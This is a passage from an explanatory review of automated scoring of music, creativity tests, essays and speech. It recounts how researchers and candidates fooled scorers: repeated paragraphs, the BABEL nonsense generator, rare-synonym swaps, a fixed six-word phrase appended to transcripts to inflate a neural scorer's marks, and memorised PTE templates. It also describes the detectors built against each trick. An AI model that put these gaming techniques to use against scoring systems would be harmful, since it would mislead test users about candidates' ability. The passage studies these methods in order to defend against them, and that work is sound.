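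Dhiman compared two kinds of scorer on these segments. One used a log of which keys and pedals the player pressed, when, and how hard. The other used audio that a software piano had generated from the same log, and processed it with a network already trained on a large amount of recorded music. The audio scorer had an R² of 0.537, compared with 0.347 for the scorer that used the log, and did better on all 19 qualities. The audio contained no information about the playing that the log lacked, so Dhiman attributes the improvement to what the network had learned from other music.

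Two further tests cast doubt on what the better scorer measures. Dhiman ran it on 631 recordings of 206 pieces, each played by several pianists. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores for different pianists playing the same piece typically varied by only 0.02. Dhiman also had the software piano play 508 other pieces, and the scores correlated at 0.62 with expert ratings of the pieces' difficulty. Dhiman takes this as evidence that the scorer captures musically meaningful features. It does, but difficulty is a feature of the piece, so if scores rise with difficulty, a candidate could get a higher one by choosing harder music. Dhiman acknowledges that the scorer may be of limited use for comparing performers.

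The same problem affects the highest accuracy figure in this field. Zhang, Liang and Dixon (2024), in *From Audio Encoders to Piano Judges*, collected 1,694 YouTube recordings by beginners, advanced students and famous pianists. Given two recordings from different levels, their best program picked the more expert player 93.6% of the time. But the levels also differed in repertoire and recording conditions, as the researchers point out, so a program could pick the right player by recognising a professional recording of a concert piece, without assessing how well anyone plays.

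They then tested the program on preliminary-round recordings from 137 entrants to the 2015 International Chopin Piano Competition, all of them highly skilled. The program had to pick which of two entrants had advanced further. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the program's best result was 57%, or 59% after extra training on half the entrants.

A newer system has made little difference. In *MAJEPPA*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 3,979 recordings, from children's practice sessions to concerts. It reached 59.7% on 130 entrants from the same competition, with a standard deviation of 9.4 points across repeated tests. On 606 performances rated by three instructors, its average error was only 6% of the range of marks. However, an average error can be this small simply because most marks lie close together, and an existing general-purpose model did almost as well.

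These competition results don't prove that the programs can't detect expression. An entrant's final placing also depends on later rounds that the programs never received. A jury has to choose among players who are all very good, and another jury might have chosen differently.

### How far music judges agree

Professional pianists disagree a good deal even about scales and arpeggios. *How does the teacher rate?* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) analyses 104 recordings of technical exercises by 39 advanced students. For each recording, one to three pianists from a pool of 45 professionals answered each of up to 12 questions on a six-point scale. Their ratings were within two points of each other about 65% of the time for most questions, but only 50% of the time for questions about legato (smoothly connected notes) and changes of loudness.

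That is very weak agreement. With this mix of two and three raters, people choosing at random on the six-point scale would be within two points of each other about 55% of the time. This comparison is a little harsh, because the real ratings clustered around 2 and 5, which makes chance agreement less likely.

The researchers also tried to predict the ratings from the recordings, after removing answers on which the pianists differed by more than three points. The table compares the average error of the best program with the error from always guessing the average rating.

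| Question | Best program | Always guessing the average |
|---|---|---|
| Do both hands start their notes together? | 1.38 | 1.57 |
| Are the note values uniform? | 1.13 | 1.31 |
| How clean is the attack? | 1.06 | 1.21 |
| Is it played with a sense of tonality? | 1.02 | 1.05 |
| Is the change in dynamics natural? | 1.27 | 1.28 |
| Is the legato even? | 1.19 | 1.19 |

All the gains are small, but they are larger for questions about timing and touch. The programs learned almost nothing about dynamics and legato. Better programs might not help, because the pianists also disagreed most on those questions, and if two professionals give the same passage a 2 and a 5, the average is a poor target for training.

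The results for singing are similar. In *Singing Timbre Popularity Assessment Based on Multimodal Large Foundation Model* (2025), two experts rated the same 30 performances on four qualities. They gave identical ratings less than 45% of the time on every quality, and 28% of the time on emotional expression. But their ratings for emotional expression were within one point of each other 83% of the time, compared with 70% for timbre, so expression was not clearly the hardest quality to agree on. A program trained on both experts' ratings matched the first expert's ratings more closely than the second expert did. The researchers conclude that a single correct rating is "a statistical fiction" and reject average error as a main measure of success.

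Agreement also depends on how much the performances differ. *What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?* (2026) reports that one expert's ratings of AI-generated clips correlate with the average of the other experts' ratings at 0.61 when the clips come from a wide range of systems, but at only 0.25 when they come from a single system. The drop from 93.6% on YouTube recordings to under 60% on Chopin entrants probably has a similar cause.

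Judges' ratings may also reflect things that an audio recording doesn't capture. In *Sight over Sound in the Judgment of Music Performance* (2013), the psychologist Chia-Jung Tsay showed people short clips of the top three finalists in international competitions and asked them to pick the winner. Professional musicians who watched silent video were right nearly half the time, compared with the one in three expected by chance. Those who heard only the sound did no better than chance, although musicians overwhelmingly say that sound matters most.

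Tsay's result suggests that the original juries, who could see the players, partly rewarded how they looked. It doesn't show that experts can't judge by ear, because a few seconds of sound may be too little to separate three excellent players. A program trained on jury decisions could learn to reward how players look if it had video, but not if it had only sound recordings. Adding video would therefore probably raise the program's agreement with juries without improving its judgment of the music.

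### Gaming in practice apps, karaoke and examinations

There is very little published evidence of people gaming music scorers. The best-known systems are for practice, so students have little to gain by cheating them. *Objective descriptors for the assessment of student music performances* (Vidwans et al., 2017) mentions two, SmartMusic and Yousician, which give students feedback when no teacher is present. People still do the scoring when the results matter more, as in band auditions or the graded examinations of the British board ABRSM. Karaoke singers swap tips for raising the machine's score, but anecdotes can't show how well the tips work or whether listeners like the result.

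Low stakes are probably only part of the explanation. Note accuracy is also hard to fake because it is part of musicianship as well as a sign of it, whereas a student can add rare words to an essay without writing any better. The greater risk is that an accuracy scorer does not measure other parts of musicianship, such as tone and phrasing. A student who practises for months with an app that rewards only correct notes at the correct time has no reason to work on these, and may end up playing accurately but without expression, even with no intention of exploiting the scorer.

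### Creativity tests

Unlike music performance tests, creativity tests have no reference like sheet music to check an answer against. The most common is the alternate uses task, which the psychologist J. P. Guilford introduced in 1967. *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as a timed task in which people list as many novel and unconventional uses as they can for an ordinary object, such as a box. Human raters traditionally score each idea for originality, which is slow when every participant produces a long list.

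The first widely used automated scorers measured semantic distance. They rely on a language program that represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words found in similar contexts have similar lists. The scorer adds up the lists for the words in an answer and compares the total with the list for the object:

originality = 1 − cosine(object, answer)

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. As a use for a brick, "build a wall" would score low because those words often appear near "brick", and "paint pigment" would score higher.

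Longer answers are at a disadvantage under this formula. Suppose that every word in an answer has a cosine of 0.10 with the object and that the words have nothing else in common. The cosine for an answer of n words is then

0.10n / √(n + 0.01n(n − 1))

A one-word answer gets an originality score of 0.90, a four-word answer gets 0.80 and a nine-word answer gets 0.71, even though each word is equally far from the object. As the answer gets longer, the unrelated parts of the words partly cancel out, but the small part they share with the object keeps adding up. Boris Forthmann and colleagues demonstrated a bias of this kind with simulated answers in 2019. Removing common words such as "and" and "for" reduced it, and a statistical correction could reduce it further. Length therefore distorts these scores as it does essay scores, but in this example it lowers them.

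The formula has a more basic weakness, since both inventive answers and nonsense can be far from the object. "Use a brick as a Tuesday" is far from ordinary uses of bricks, but it isn't a use. A distance-based creativity scorer can therefore give full marks to a surprising idea that makes no sense, much as an accuracy-based music scorer can give full marks to a correct performance that nobody wants to hear.

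In *Beyond Semantic Distance* (2023), Peter Organisciak and colleagues trained language models to predict human ratings of creativity test answers, rather than relying mainly on semantic distance. They used about 27,000 rated answers from nine earlier studies. The best model's predictions correlated with human ratings at 0.81, compared with 0.12 to 0.26 for existing semantic-distance scorers. Measuring semantic distance with the newer models' richer representations of language improved on the older scorers but fell well short of training on ratings, so most of the gain came from learning what raters liked. *S-DAT* (2025) presents an automated system for scoring such tests in several languages, and other researchers have built scorers for drawings, metaphors and scientific ideas.

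Organisciak's scorer is very close to a reward model, except that it learned from ratings instead of comparisons. Its correlation of 0.81 is higher than many of the essay-scoring figures, but it was measured on answers written by people who expected human readers.

Researchers have begun to use the scorer on AI output. *A Systematic Assessment of OpenAI o1-Preview for Higher Order Thinking in Education* (2024) used it to rate the originality of one model's uses for a paperclip, a brick and a can. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) used the same service to compare several models, each of which had to produce 100 uses per object. One version of the instructions asked for practical ideas and the other for unconventional ones. If a model's score rises under the second version, its ideas may be more original, or it may be producing more of the wording that raters in the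 nine original studies happened to reward. People would have to rate the models' answers too to determine which explanation is right.

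## Experiments that tried to fool essay and speech scorers

Ordinary samples contain few answers designed to exploit a scorer, so researchers who want to know how it treats them usually have to produce their own. ETS did this with e-rater in a study published in 2001.

### Experts against e-rater

Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001), in *Stumping E-Rater*, invited writing experts to trick e-rater. Twenty-seven people sent in essays, including linguistics professors, graduate students and ETS's own specialists in writing tests. The researchers told the writers how e-rater worked, including some of the cue words it used. They asked each writer for two essays on each of two GRE questions, one that e-rater would mark too high and one too low. Two trained raters then marked the essays from 1 to 6 without knowing what each writer had intended.

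| Writer's prediction | Essays | Prediction correct | Correct, with a gap of at least one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-rater will mark it too high | 30 | 26 | 20 |
| E-rater will mark it too low | 24 | 10 | 6 |
| No prediction | 9 | | |

The experts found it much easier to write essays that e-rater scored too high than essays it scored too low. This makes sense, because anyone who knows what e-rater counts can add more of it. For e-rater to score an essay too low, the essay has to be good in ways the program can't measure and lack most of what it can measure, and few good essays are like that. According to *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 statement by NCTE, the American association of English teachers, the undervalued essays included some with subtle transitions between ideas or frequent literary allusions.

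The essay that best fooled e-rater repeated the same paragraphs 37 times, as Gao and colleagues recount. It got the highest possible mark from e-rater and the lowest from a human reader. Repeating a paragraph with a reworded first sentence, a few new key words and the other sentences in a different order also worked well. Other writers rambled, argued badly or missed the point, but used relevant vocabulary and complex sentences. Some repeated key phrases from the question and agreed with an argument they were supposed to analyse.

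The two human raters had no unusual difficulty with these essays. Their marks correlated at 0.82, while e-rater's marks correlated with theirs at only 0.42 and 0.37. On ordinary GRE essays, a later version of e-rater correlated with a human rater at 0.76 to 0.80. The versions differ, so the comparison is rough, but most of the drop probably comes from the writers' attempts to fool e-rater.

Powers and colleagues concluded that e-rater might give inaccurate marks if it were the only scorer in a high-stakes test. *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014), a shorter account of the study, reports that ETS later added flags that send repetitive essays directly to human raters. Such a flag catches the essay that repeated the same text 37 times, but not one that makes a bad argument in varied and relevant language.

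### The BABEL generator

In 2014 Perelman and three students, Louis Sobel, Damien Jiang and Milo Beckman, wrote the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator (BABEL), a program that produces nonsense essays. A user enters one to three keywords, and the program returns paragraphs of long, rare words arranged in what look like normal sentences. The group based most of the design on ETS's published list of e-rater features and finished it in four weekly meetings.

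Cahill and colleagues trace BABEL to an older program, the Dada Engine, which builds random text from a grammar, a set of sentence patterns with gaps for particular types of word. The patterns are easy to spot in the results. In one published essay, vacation "has not, and in all likelihood never will be trite", and another essay repeats the phrase with "haphazard" in place of "trite".

All four scoring engines the group could use gave BABEL essays high marks. Pearson had refused Perelman access to its engine in 2012, saying he wanted to show why it didn't work. Perelman's detailed results are for e-rater, which he used through Score It Now, ETS's paid practice site for the GRE. BABEL essays were normally about 500 words long, the limit for some of the other engines. E-rater accepted up to 1,000, so Perelman also made longer essays by generating two from the same keywords and mixing their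 paragraphs at random.

Perelman submitted 38 essays in 19 pairs. All got at least a 4, and 16 got a 6, the highest mark. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, which he presents as evidence that e-rater rewards length. But he doesn't give the lengths of the other 22 essays. If most of them were just as long, length can't explain why some essays got a 6 and others a 4 or 5. ETS's own tests partly support him, since e-rater gave mostly 4s and 5s to the BABEL essays that Cahill and colleagues generated without doubling their length.

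The essays also contained plain errors, such as "a affirmation" and "enlightenmented". Perelman cites research in which Criterion, the classroom version of e-rater, caught only about 25% of preposition errors and 40% of article errors. A scorer that misses this many errors can rate clumsy nonsense as if it were accurate prose. Making an error detector more sensitive usually makes it flag more correct English too, and about a fifth of Criterion's preposition warnings were already wrong.

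BABEL showed that an essay could get top marks from e-rater without meaning anything. It gives much weaker evidence about examinations, because no candidate could write this way from memory for half an hour. In a real GRE, a human rater would also have read the essay, but the practice site had no human rater.

### Rare synonyms and other small changes

A candidate could much more easily memorise a list of impressive synonyms. Isaac Bejar and three colleagues tested this trick on GRE essays in a study also published in 2014. According to Cahill and colleagues, a program randomly replaced up to 5% of the words in each essay with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80% and 90% of the essays kept the same e-rater score.

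The trick may still have affected the essays whose scores didn't change, because rounding can hide a small gain. If e-rater's scores are rounded to whole numbers, and the unrounded scores are spread evenly between boundaries, a gain of 0.1 points would push one essay in ten over a boundary and leave the other nine scores unchanged. On these assumptions, a change in 10–20% of scores implies an average gain of about 0.1 to 0.2 points, provided that all the changes were upward. Even a gain that small could decide whether a candidate near a boundary gets a 4 or a 5.

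Perelman objects that the experiment replaced too few words. Five per cent is only ten words in a 200-word essay, and a determined candidate might manage more. Average word length rises in proportion to the number of words replaced. If the whole score did too, replacing a quarter of the words would add between half a point and a full point. But a candidate who changed that many words would probably misuse some of them, and e-rater checks whether neighbouring words normally go together. The gain may therefore level off well before a full point.

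Also in 2014, Derrick Higgins and Michael Heilman proposed a general method for measuring how easily a scoring program can be fooled. Cahill and colleagues report that Higgins and Heilman tried it on three open-source programs that had done best in a contest on scoring short answers. They altered real answers to test whether the programs favored longer answers, words from the question, or general academic vocabulary. Some of these simple changes had large effects on scores, but the effects varied greatly between programs, and a program's design was not enough to predict them.

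All three programs had done well in the same contest, so agreeing well with human raters evidently didn't make them equally resistant to gaming. The results also make it risky to generalise from e-rater, whether from the small effect of synonyms on its scores or from the high scores it gave BABEL essays. The method is useful because each original answer serves as the comparison for its altered version. A developer can use the same changes to test any engine, although a person should also re-mark a sample in case some changes improved the answers.

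### Neural scorers that are too stable and too sensitive

E-rater's developers chose its features, so an attacker could read about them. Neural scorers learn their own features, but they can still be fooled. *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) describes two faults in deep-learning essay scorers. An overstable scorer hardly changes its mark after large changes to the essay, while an oversensitive one changes its mark a lot after a small edit.

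The researchers investigated these faults with integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each word in an essay contributes to its mark. It starts from a neutral input, such as a blank text, and moves towards the real essay in small steps. At each step it measures how sensitive the mark is to each word, then adds up these measurements. Gao and colleagues cite this work as evidence that essay scorers rely on shallow cues, including specific trigger words.

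A program can have both faults if it gives credit for individual words instead of what they mean together. For example, a hypothetical scorer starts every essay at 2 and adds a fixed value for each word, wherever it appears. Most words add nothing, but "moreover" adds 0.3 and "consequently" adds 0.4. Shuffling all the sentences would destroy the argument without changing the mark, while adding each of those two words once, in any position, would raise the mark by 0.7 without improving the argument.

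Page's word counts from the 1960s had the first fault for the same reason. A modern neural network can use word order, but training only rewards it for matching human marks. If individual words are enough to predict most of the marks in a sample of honest essays, training does little to make the network learn how sentences fit together. A test for gaming should include both kinds of edit, because a scorer that ignores padding may still respond to a few well-chosen words.

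### The ETS detector and Perelman's reply

ETS responded to BABEL by building a detector. Cahill and colleagues chose 100 questions from three high-stakes tests and generated at least 1,000 BABEL essays for each. They also collected candidates' essays on the same questions, chosen so that the two groups had similar e-rater scores. They then trained a random forest, which takes a vote among many simple decision trees, to separate the groups using the same features that e-rater uses for scoring. The detector correctly classified all 41,260 essays held out of training, including 21,851 from BABEL.

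The features made this easy. The researchers compared the groups using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 when two sets of values have the same distribution and 1 when they don't overlap. For vocabulary, measured by word rarity, it was 1.00 in all five tasks they studied, so a single cut-off would have separated practically every BABEL essay from the real ones. The statistic was at least 0.97 for average word length, but never above 0.37 for spelling and punctuation errors.

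E-rater already had all this information when it gave the nonsense essays 4s and 5s. Cahill and colleagues explain that the engine uses only the value of each feature and doesn't check whether that value is normal for a human writer. In a weighted sum, rarer vocabulary earns more credit, even when it is rarer than anything a real candidate has written.

To check that the detector wouldn't accuse honest candidates, the researchers also ran it on 434,656 essays from real tests. It flagged 76 according to the paper's abstract, but the figures for the separate tasks add up to 90, and the 76 all come from one task. Either way, it flagged only about one essay in 5,000. Human raters had given 89 of the 90 a mark of 0 or 1 or judged them impossible to score, and had given the other a 2.

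| Task | Candidates' essays checked | Flagged | Average cohesion, BABEL | Average cohesion, candidates | Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic for cohesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate admission, opinion essay | 70,874 | 1 | 0.096 | 0.126 | 0.90 |
| Graduate admission, critique of an argument | 71,023 | 1 | 0.092 | 0.114 | 0.94 |
| Teacher training, opinion essay | 10,749 | 0 | 0.095 | 0.135 | 0.98 |
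| English proficiency, opinion essay | 142,888 | 12 | 0.093 | 0.132 | 0.98 |
| English proficiency, summary of two sources | 139,122 | 76 | 0.093 | 0.103 | 0.60 |

The last three columns show a more general measure that ETS developed at the same time. It averages the cosine used by the creativity scorers over all pairs of content words in an essay. Words in a sensible essay tend to be related, so the average is higher than in random text. Because this measure doesn't depend on BABEL's vocabulary, it could catch other kinds of nonsense. It worked well on the first four tasks. On the fifth, many candidates' summaries had cohesion as low as BABEL's, so a strict cut-off would flag honest work. It also wouldn't catch the essay with paragraphs repeated 37 times, since repetition doesn't make the words less related.

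One of the flagged essays suggests that a milder form of the synonym trick that Bejar's group tested occurs in real tests. The candidate wrote about a "perusing" section, apparently meaning a reading section, and about flatworms without any "characteristic" predators, apparently meaning natural ones. Someone seems to have used a thesaurus, badly, to replace words in an ordinary summary, though the candidate may simply have had poor English.

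Cahill and colleagues suggest that the program could report a score of 0 for a flagged essay in an online practice test with no human raters. They acknowledge that they dealt with only one strategy, and that developers usually address a trick only after learning of it.

Perelman replied in 2020 that the detector solves a problem that does not exist, because nobody can run BABEL in an examination. He worries about candidates who use the same methods by hand, by padding their essays and memorising long words. He expects the detector to miss such essays, and he says students could easily learn to write pairs such as "undoubtedly and indubitably". The flag also leaves the scoring formula unchanged, and the newer engine still gave many of the nonsense essays fairly high marks.

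Perelman is probably right about what the detector would miss. It was trained on essays whose vocabulary was far outside the human range, and an essay with a dozen rare words added would still be well within that range. Cahill and colleagues say that pure nonsense is easier to identify than nonsense mixed with reasonable text. But they doubt that an essay containing only a little nonsense would fool e-rater as well, and the synonym experiment supports them.

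The disagreement is therefore about essays that are mostly genuine. As the share of nonsense increases, e-rater's overmarking and the chance of detection should both increase, but it matters which increases first. Researchers could test this by mixing BABEL sentences into real essays at 10%, 25% and 50%, then comparing e-rater's marks with human ones. Neither Perelman nor Cahill and colleagues did this.

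### A fixed phrase that raised speaking marks

A 2020 Cambridge experiment on speech came closer to using mostly genuine answers. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks On Spoken Language Assessment Systems*, Raina, Gales and Knill looked for one short phrase that would raise any candidate's mark. They used a business English test in which candidates speak for up to a minute on a set topic. The neural scorer worked from transcripts, and the researchers added the same six words to the end of each one. The average answer had 79 words, so more than 90% of the text was the candidate's own.

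The table shows results for 202 candidates on a scale from 0 to 6. The feature-based scorer also used the transcript but relied on hand-made measures.

| | Neural scorer, original answers | Neural scorer, with the phrase | Feature-based scorer, original answers | Feature-based scorer, with the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average mark | 3.49 | 4.33 | 3.88 | 4.02 |
| Correlation with examiners | 0.749 | 0.700 | 0.749 | 0.749 |
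| Marks within half a grade of the examiner's | 59.9% | 27.2% | 54.0% | 49.0% |

The phrase raised the neural scorer's average mark by 0.84, almost a whole grade, but the scorer's correlation with examiners hardly fell. Most candidates' marks rose by a similar amount, and correlation isn't affected by a uniform shift. If every candidate learned the phrase, a testing organisation that monitored only correlation could easily overlook the attack. It would notice much sooner if it tracked the average mark or the share of marks close to the examiner's.

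The feature-based scorer gained only 0.14, so a large gap between the two scorers was a good sign of tampering. Raina and colleagues found that comparing the scores detected the phrase better than the three other methods they tried. However, a phrase chosen to evade this method still raised the neural scorer's average to 4.15. Another phrase, chosen to fool the feature-based scorer, raised that scorer's average from 3.88 to 4.27 but had almost no effect on the neural one.

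The researchers added the phrase to the transcripts instead of having candidates speak it, which assumes that speech recognition would have transcribed it correctly. The software got about one word in five wrong on this test, so it might have made errors in a spoken phrase. The researchers could also score many trial phrases before choosing one, which an ordinary candidate cannot do.

### Penalising a shortcut during training

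Flags and comparisons look for suspicious answers after a scorer is finished. Gao and colleagues instead tried to make the scorer depend less on a known proxy in the first place. They write their test for a shortcut as

ρ(ŷ, z) ≫ ρ(y, z)

Here ŷ and y are again the program's and the examiners' marks, and z is a proxy such as the number of words spoken. The symbol ≫ means "much greater than". The letter ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of two lists instead of their exact values:

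ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of answers. The test needs no knowledge of how a scorer works, because anyone with its marks and the recordings can calculate both sides.

| Proxy | Correlation with examiners' marks | Correlation with text-based scorer | Correlation with audio-based scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
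| Number of different words | 0.68 | 0.91 | not reported |
| Speaking time | 0.45 | not reported | 0.71 |
| Speech recogniser's average confidence | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

Only the measures of length are shortcuts here. Neither scorer relies too heavily on the speech recogniser's confidence, which probably depends partly on how clearly the candidate speaks.

To reduce the reliance on length, the researchers changed what training tries to minimise. For a single proxy, the new criterion is

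loss = −ρ(ŷ, y) + λ × ρ(ŷ, z)

The first term rewards agreement with examiners, and the second penalises agreement with the proxy. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and at λ = 0 the scorer is trained only to rank candidates in the examiners' order. Ranks make the two terms comparable even though marks run from 1 to 6 and word counts can exceed 100. Ranks change in jumps, which ordinary training methods can't handle, so the researchers used a smooth approximation. Without any penalty, switching from squared errors to ranks barely changed agreement, which went from 0.758 to 0.761.

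The researchers then tried values of λ from 0 to 0.30. The text-based scorer's correlation with word count fell to the examiners' level at about λ = 0.13, and the audio-based scorer's correlation with speaking time did so at about λ = 0.17. Gao and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as minimal for text and moderate for audio.

The formula puts a rough limit on how far agreement with examiners should fall. Lowering the text-based scorer's correlation with word count from 0.874 to 0.659 reduces the penalty by 0.13 × 0.215, or about 0.028. A scorer that minimises the loss should not lose more agreement than this, so its agreement with examiners should stay above roughly 0.73. The same calculation for the audio-based scorer allows a drop of about 0.04, from 0.61 to 0.57. The actual drops on the test answers could be somewhat larger, because training minimises the loss on a different set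 of answers.

With a stronger penalty, both scorers followed length less closely than examiners do, but their agreement with examiners fell more sharply. Gao and colleagues suggest that a test designer might accept this loss of agreement to discourage malpractice. Removing the effect of length altogether, by subtracting word count from the original text-based scorer's marks until the two no longer correlated, would lower agreement with examiners from 0.76 to about 0.38, judging from the published correlations. Retraining might preserve more agreement than subtraction, but much of the information the scorer uses to judge ability is correlated with how much people say.

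The penalty was fairly selective. The text-based scorer's correlation with the number of different words fell along with its correlation with word count, as expected, but its correlation with the recogniser's confidence changed little until λ was high. The method works only for proxies that someone has thought of and can compute, so it would not have found the six-word phrase from the earlier experiment unless the researchers already knew to look for it.

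Gao and colleagues also didn't test the retrained scorers on padded answers, so the protection against malpractice is inferred from ordinary answers. Examiners' marks correlate with word count at 0.66 partly because able speakers have more to say. A program can reach the same correlation by rewarding length itself, and a candidate who keeps talking will then still gain, though less than before retraining. To measure that gain, the researchers could lengthen real answers without adding content and score them again.

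### From staged attacks to ordinary candidates

A single successful attack proves that a scorer can give a high mark to bad work, but not how often this happens in a live test. That depends on how many candidates try the trick, how well they manage it under pressure, and how often a flag or a human rater catches them. The experiments measured none of these, apart from one flag's false alarms. ETS flagged very few essays, but it was counting essays that resemble BABEL's output, so the count is almost no help in estimating how many candidates pad their work.

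The attackers had advantages that most candidates lack. The experts in the 2001 study had a description of e-rater, Perelman could submit as many practice essays as he was willing to pay for, and the Cambridge researchers could query their own scorer. GRE candidates had 30 minutes for each essay and got no feedback while writing. Fooling e-rater would also have gained them little, because ETS used it on the GRE only to check a human rater's mark. The same trick would help a candidate much more in a test marked only by a program.

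In other ways, experiments like these may underestimate the problem. Twenty-seven experts wrote 63 essays and then stopped, whereas a coaching company can learn from thousands of clients' results over several years and keep the advice that works. A client who would normally get a 4 may need only one more point, rather than a 6 for nonsense, and can combine real ability with some padding and a memorised template. The result would look like a slightly better honest essay, both to a detector and in the overall agreement figures.

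A randomised experiment would give a clearer answer. Researchers could teach half the candidates to write better and the other half to exploit the automated scorer, then give everyone the same question and time limit. If the second group's scores rose more with the automated scorer than with human raters who didn't know which training each candidate had received, the difference would be a direct estimate of how much ordinary people can gain by gaming the scorer.

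## Coaching and disputed scores in live tests

Without such an experiment, the best evidence about ordinary candidates comes from live tests. People who need a visa or a university place have stronger reasons to game a scorer than researchers do, and they can change tactics when the scorer changes. But nobody assigns them to coaching at random, and usually only the testing organisation, which has an interest in the results, can run extra answers through the scorer.

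### Templates and coaching for PTE Academic

*Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Pearson tries to catch memorised essays in its Test of English (PTE) Academic. Memorising a whole essay is little use when a test draws on many questions, but a template fits nearly all of them. One template from the web opens with "a colossal upsurge" in some belief, which the candidate fills in, and then argues against that belief in words that would suit any subject. Essay scorers tend to reward the template's long words, linking phrases and varied sentences, which a candidate can reproduce with very little English.

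Speaking templates are cruder. *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems*, a Pearson paper by Hughes and Clesham (2024), gives one for a 40-second picture description task. It consists mostly of "I can see" followed by a colour or a number, and some candidates choose the colours before they see the picture. Hughes and Clesham say the resulting answer doesn't score particularly well. Neither paper measures how many points a template adds, so the popularity of templates shows only that candidates believe they help.

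Candidates pick up these beliefs from forums, videos and paid coaches. Richardson, Leaton Gray and colleagues surveyed 486 candidates and interviewed 21 in 2021 and 2022 for *Computer-based tests and machine marking*, a University College London study done in partnership with Pearson. Just over 40% of respondents had signed up for private classes or coaching. One interviewee advised saying anything, even song lyrics, when a task made no sense. Others had heard that they should sound British, or speak "more like a robot" without stressing particular words. Another, who had failed three times to reach 79 in speaking, decided that fluency mattered more than varied vocabulary and memorised a template.

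Some coaches try to work out the scoring formula. One tutor who was interviewed had taken the test ten times to learn how to raise a score. The tutor said that language schools in China had compared thousands of score reports, far more than a single candidate could, to estimate how much each task contributed to the score.

It is hard to tell how much of the advice works. After several failed attempts, one candidate was coached on pace, intonation and pronunciation and got 90 in speaking, but the coaching may simply have improved the candidate's speech. Hughes and Clesham say that the advice about accents and robotic delivery rests on mistaken ideas about the scorer. The advice to keep talking is more plausible, since Gao and colleagues found, on a different test, that automated marks were more closely related to the amount of speech than examiners' marks were.

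Most candidates trust the scorer anyway. In the University College London survey, 83% called the test fair. Barrow's *Test Taker Perspectives* reports on a Pearson survey of 663 people who took a revised version of the test in early 2024. Of these, 77% agreed that AI-marked tests are fair, reliable and trustworthy, and 81% thought AI more objective than human markers, though several of the 20 people interviewed wanted humans to help mark speaking. Both studies recruited people through Pearson. Trust is also weak evidence of accuracy, because candidates have little reason to complain about a score that is too high. One person interviewed by Richardson and colleagues believed their score was above their real ability.

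### How Pearson detects templates

PTE Academic has always given zero to answers that are plainly off topic, but a template filled in with words from the question can look relevant. In 2022 Pearson added detectors for one writing task and two speaking tasks. Each detector gave an answer a gaming score from 0 to 1, estimating how likely a human rater would be to judge that the candidate had gamed the task. Answers that scored above a set threshold got zero without human review.

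Samant and colleagues explain how an essay detector of this kind works. Pearson collects known templates and cuts them into short pieces, because candidates often combine parts of several. The program then compares the essay, a few words at a time, with the template pieces and the question. It measures similarity by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another, so changing a few words doesn't hide a match.

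Words that match neither a template nor the question count as the candidate's own. If a 250-word essay has 180 words from templates and 20 others from the question, the remaining 50 words, or 20%, are the candidate's. An honest essay with a few stock phrases might have 230 such words, or 92%. The program counts the words that don't come from templates, the words that don't come from the question, and the words that come from neither, and also calculates each count as a percentage. A random forest, the method ETS used against BABEL, turns these six measures into a decision.

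Experts labelled 319 essays as having little or no templating, some, or significant templating. Samant and colleagues trained the detector on 213 of them to identify significant templating, then tested it on the other 106.

| Experts' label | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Significant templating | 32 | 23 |
| Some, little or none | 0 | 51 |

The detector caught 58% of the heavily templated essays and raised no false alarms. It missed some essays because their templates weren't on its list, and others because they contained less template text.

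Fifty-one essays are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A detector that wrongly flagged 6% of acceptable essays would have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 51. If one live essay in ten were heavily templated, almost half of all flags would be wrong at that error rate.

A larger check by Pearson is more reassuring. Hughes and Clesham report that two people independently judged 2,000 randomly chosen essays and agreed on 1,530. Of those 1,530, the detector flagged 16 (about 1%) that both people had cleared. On 1,000 spoken answers, it flagged none that both people had cleared.

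Pearson then re-examined the 16 essays and decided that the detector had been right about all of them, because they contained a lot of template text. But under Pearson's rules for human raters, the candidate's own words must also fail to answer the question adequately or to show a good-faith attempt, and the paper gives no evidence that they failed. The two raters may have missed the templates, as Hughes and Clesham suggest, or they may have recognised them and still thought the essays acceptable.

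Human raters find these decisions difficult. On another 4,000 essays, two raters who only had to say whether an essay contained any templating agreed 77% of the time, with a kappa of 0.45. Samant and colleagues explain that raters often give a template the benefit of the doubt at first, and recognise it only after seeing nearly the same wording several times. A program that compares each essay with a large collection has a clear advantage in spotting this repetition. Good agreement with human raters therefore can't rule out gaming, since a new template may earn too high a mark from both the raters and the automated scorer.

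### New templates after each update

After Pearson released its first essay detector, the share of essays it flagged fell steadily. Samant and colleagues doubted that candidates had given up templates, so they looked at recent essays and at social media, where people were saying that the "algorithm had changed". They found that candidates had moved to new templates. Pearson updated its list and began automatically searching answers for repeated wording. Each new version caught more essays at first, then fewer as candidates adapted. Samant and colleagues withhold the dates and percentages, so outsiders can't tell how quickly candidates adapted.

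In *Navigating the latest research, innovations and product developments in language testing*, a Pearson slide presentation, Rowlands interprets a fall in flagged tests as a sign that candidates are behaving better. The number of flags would also fall if candidates switched to templates the detector couldn't detect. Pearson could check for this by running a newer detector on old answers. If it found many templates that the earlier version had missed, much of the apparent improvement was evasion.

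Some of the improvement may be real. Samant and colleagues found that online coaches increasingly tell candidates to write about the question, fill a template's gaps with more than single words and check their grammar. Candidates who follow this advice have to use more English of their own, so a detector that misses many templates can still make templates less useful to people with weak English.

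### Human review and the August 2025 changes

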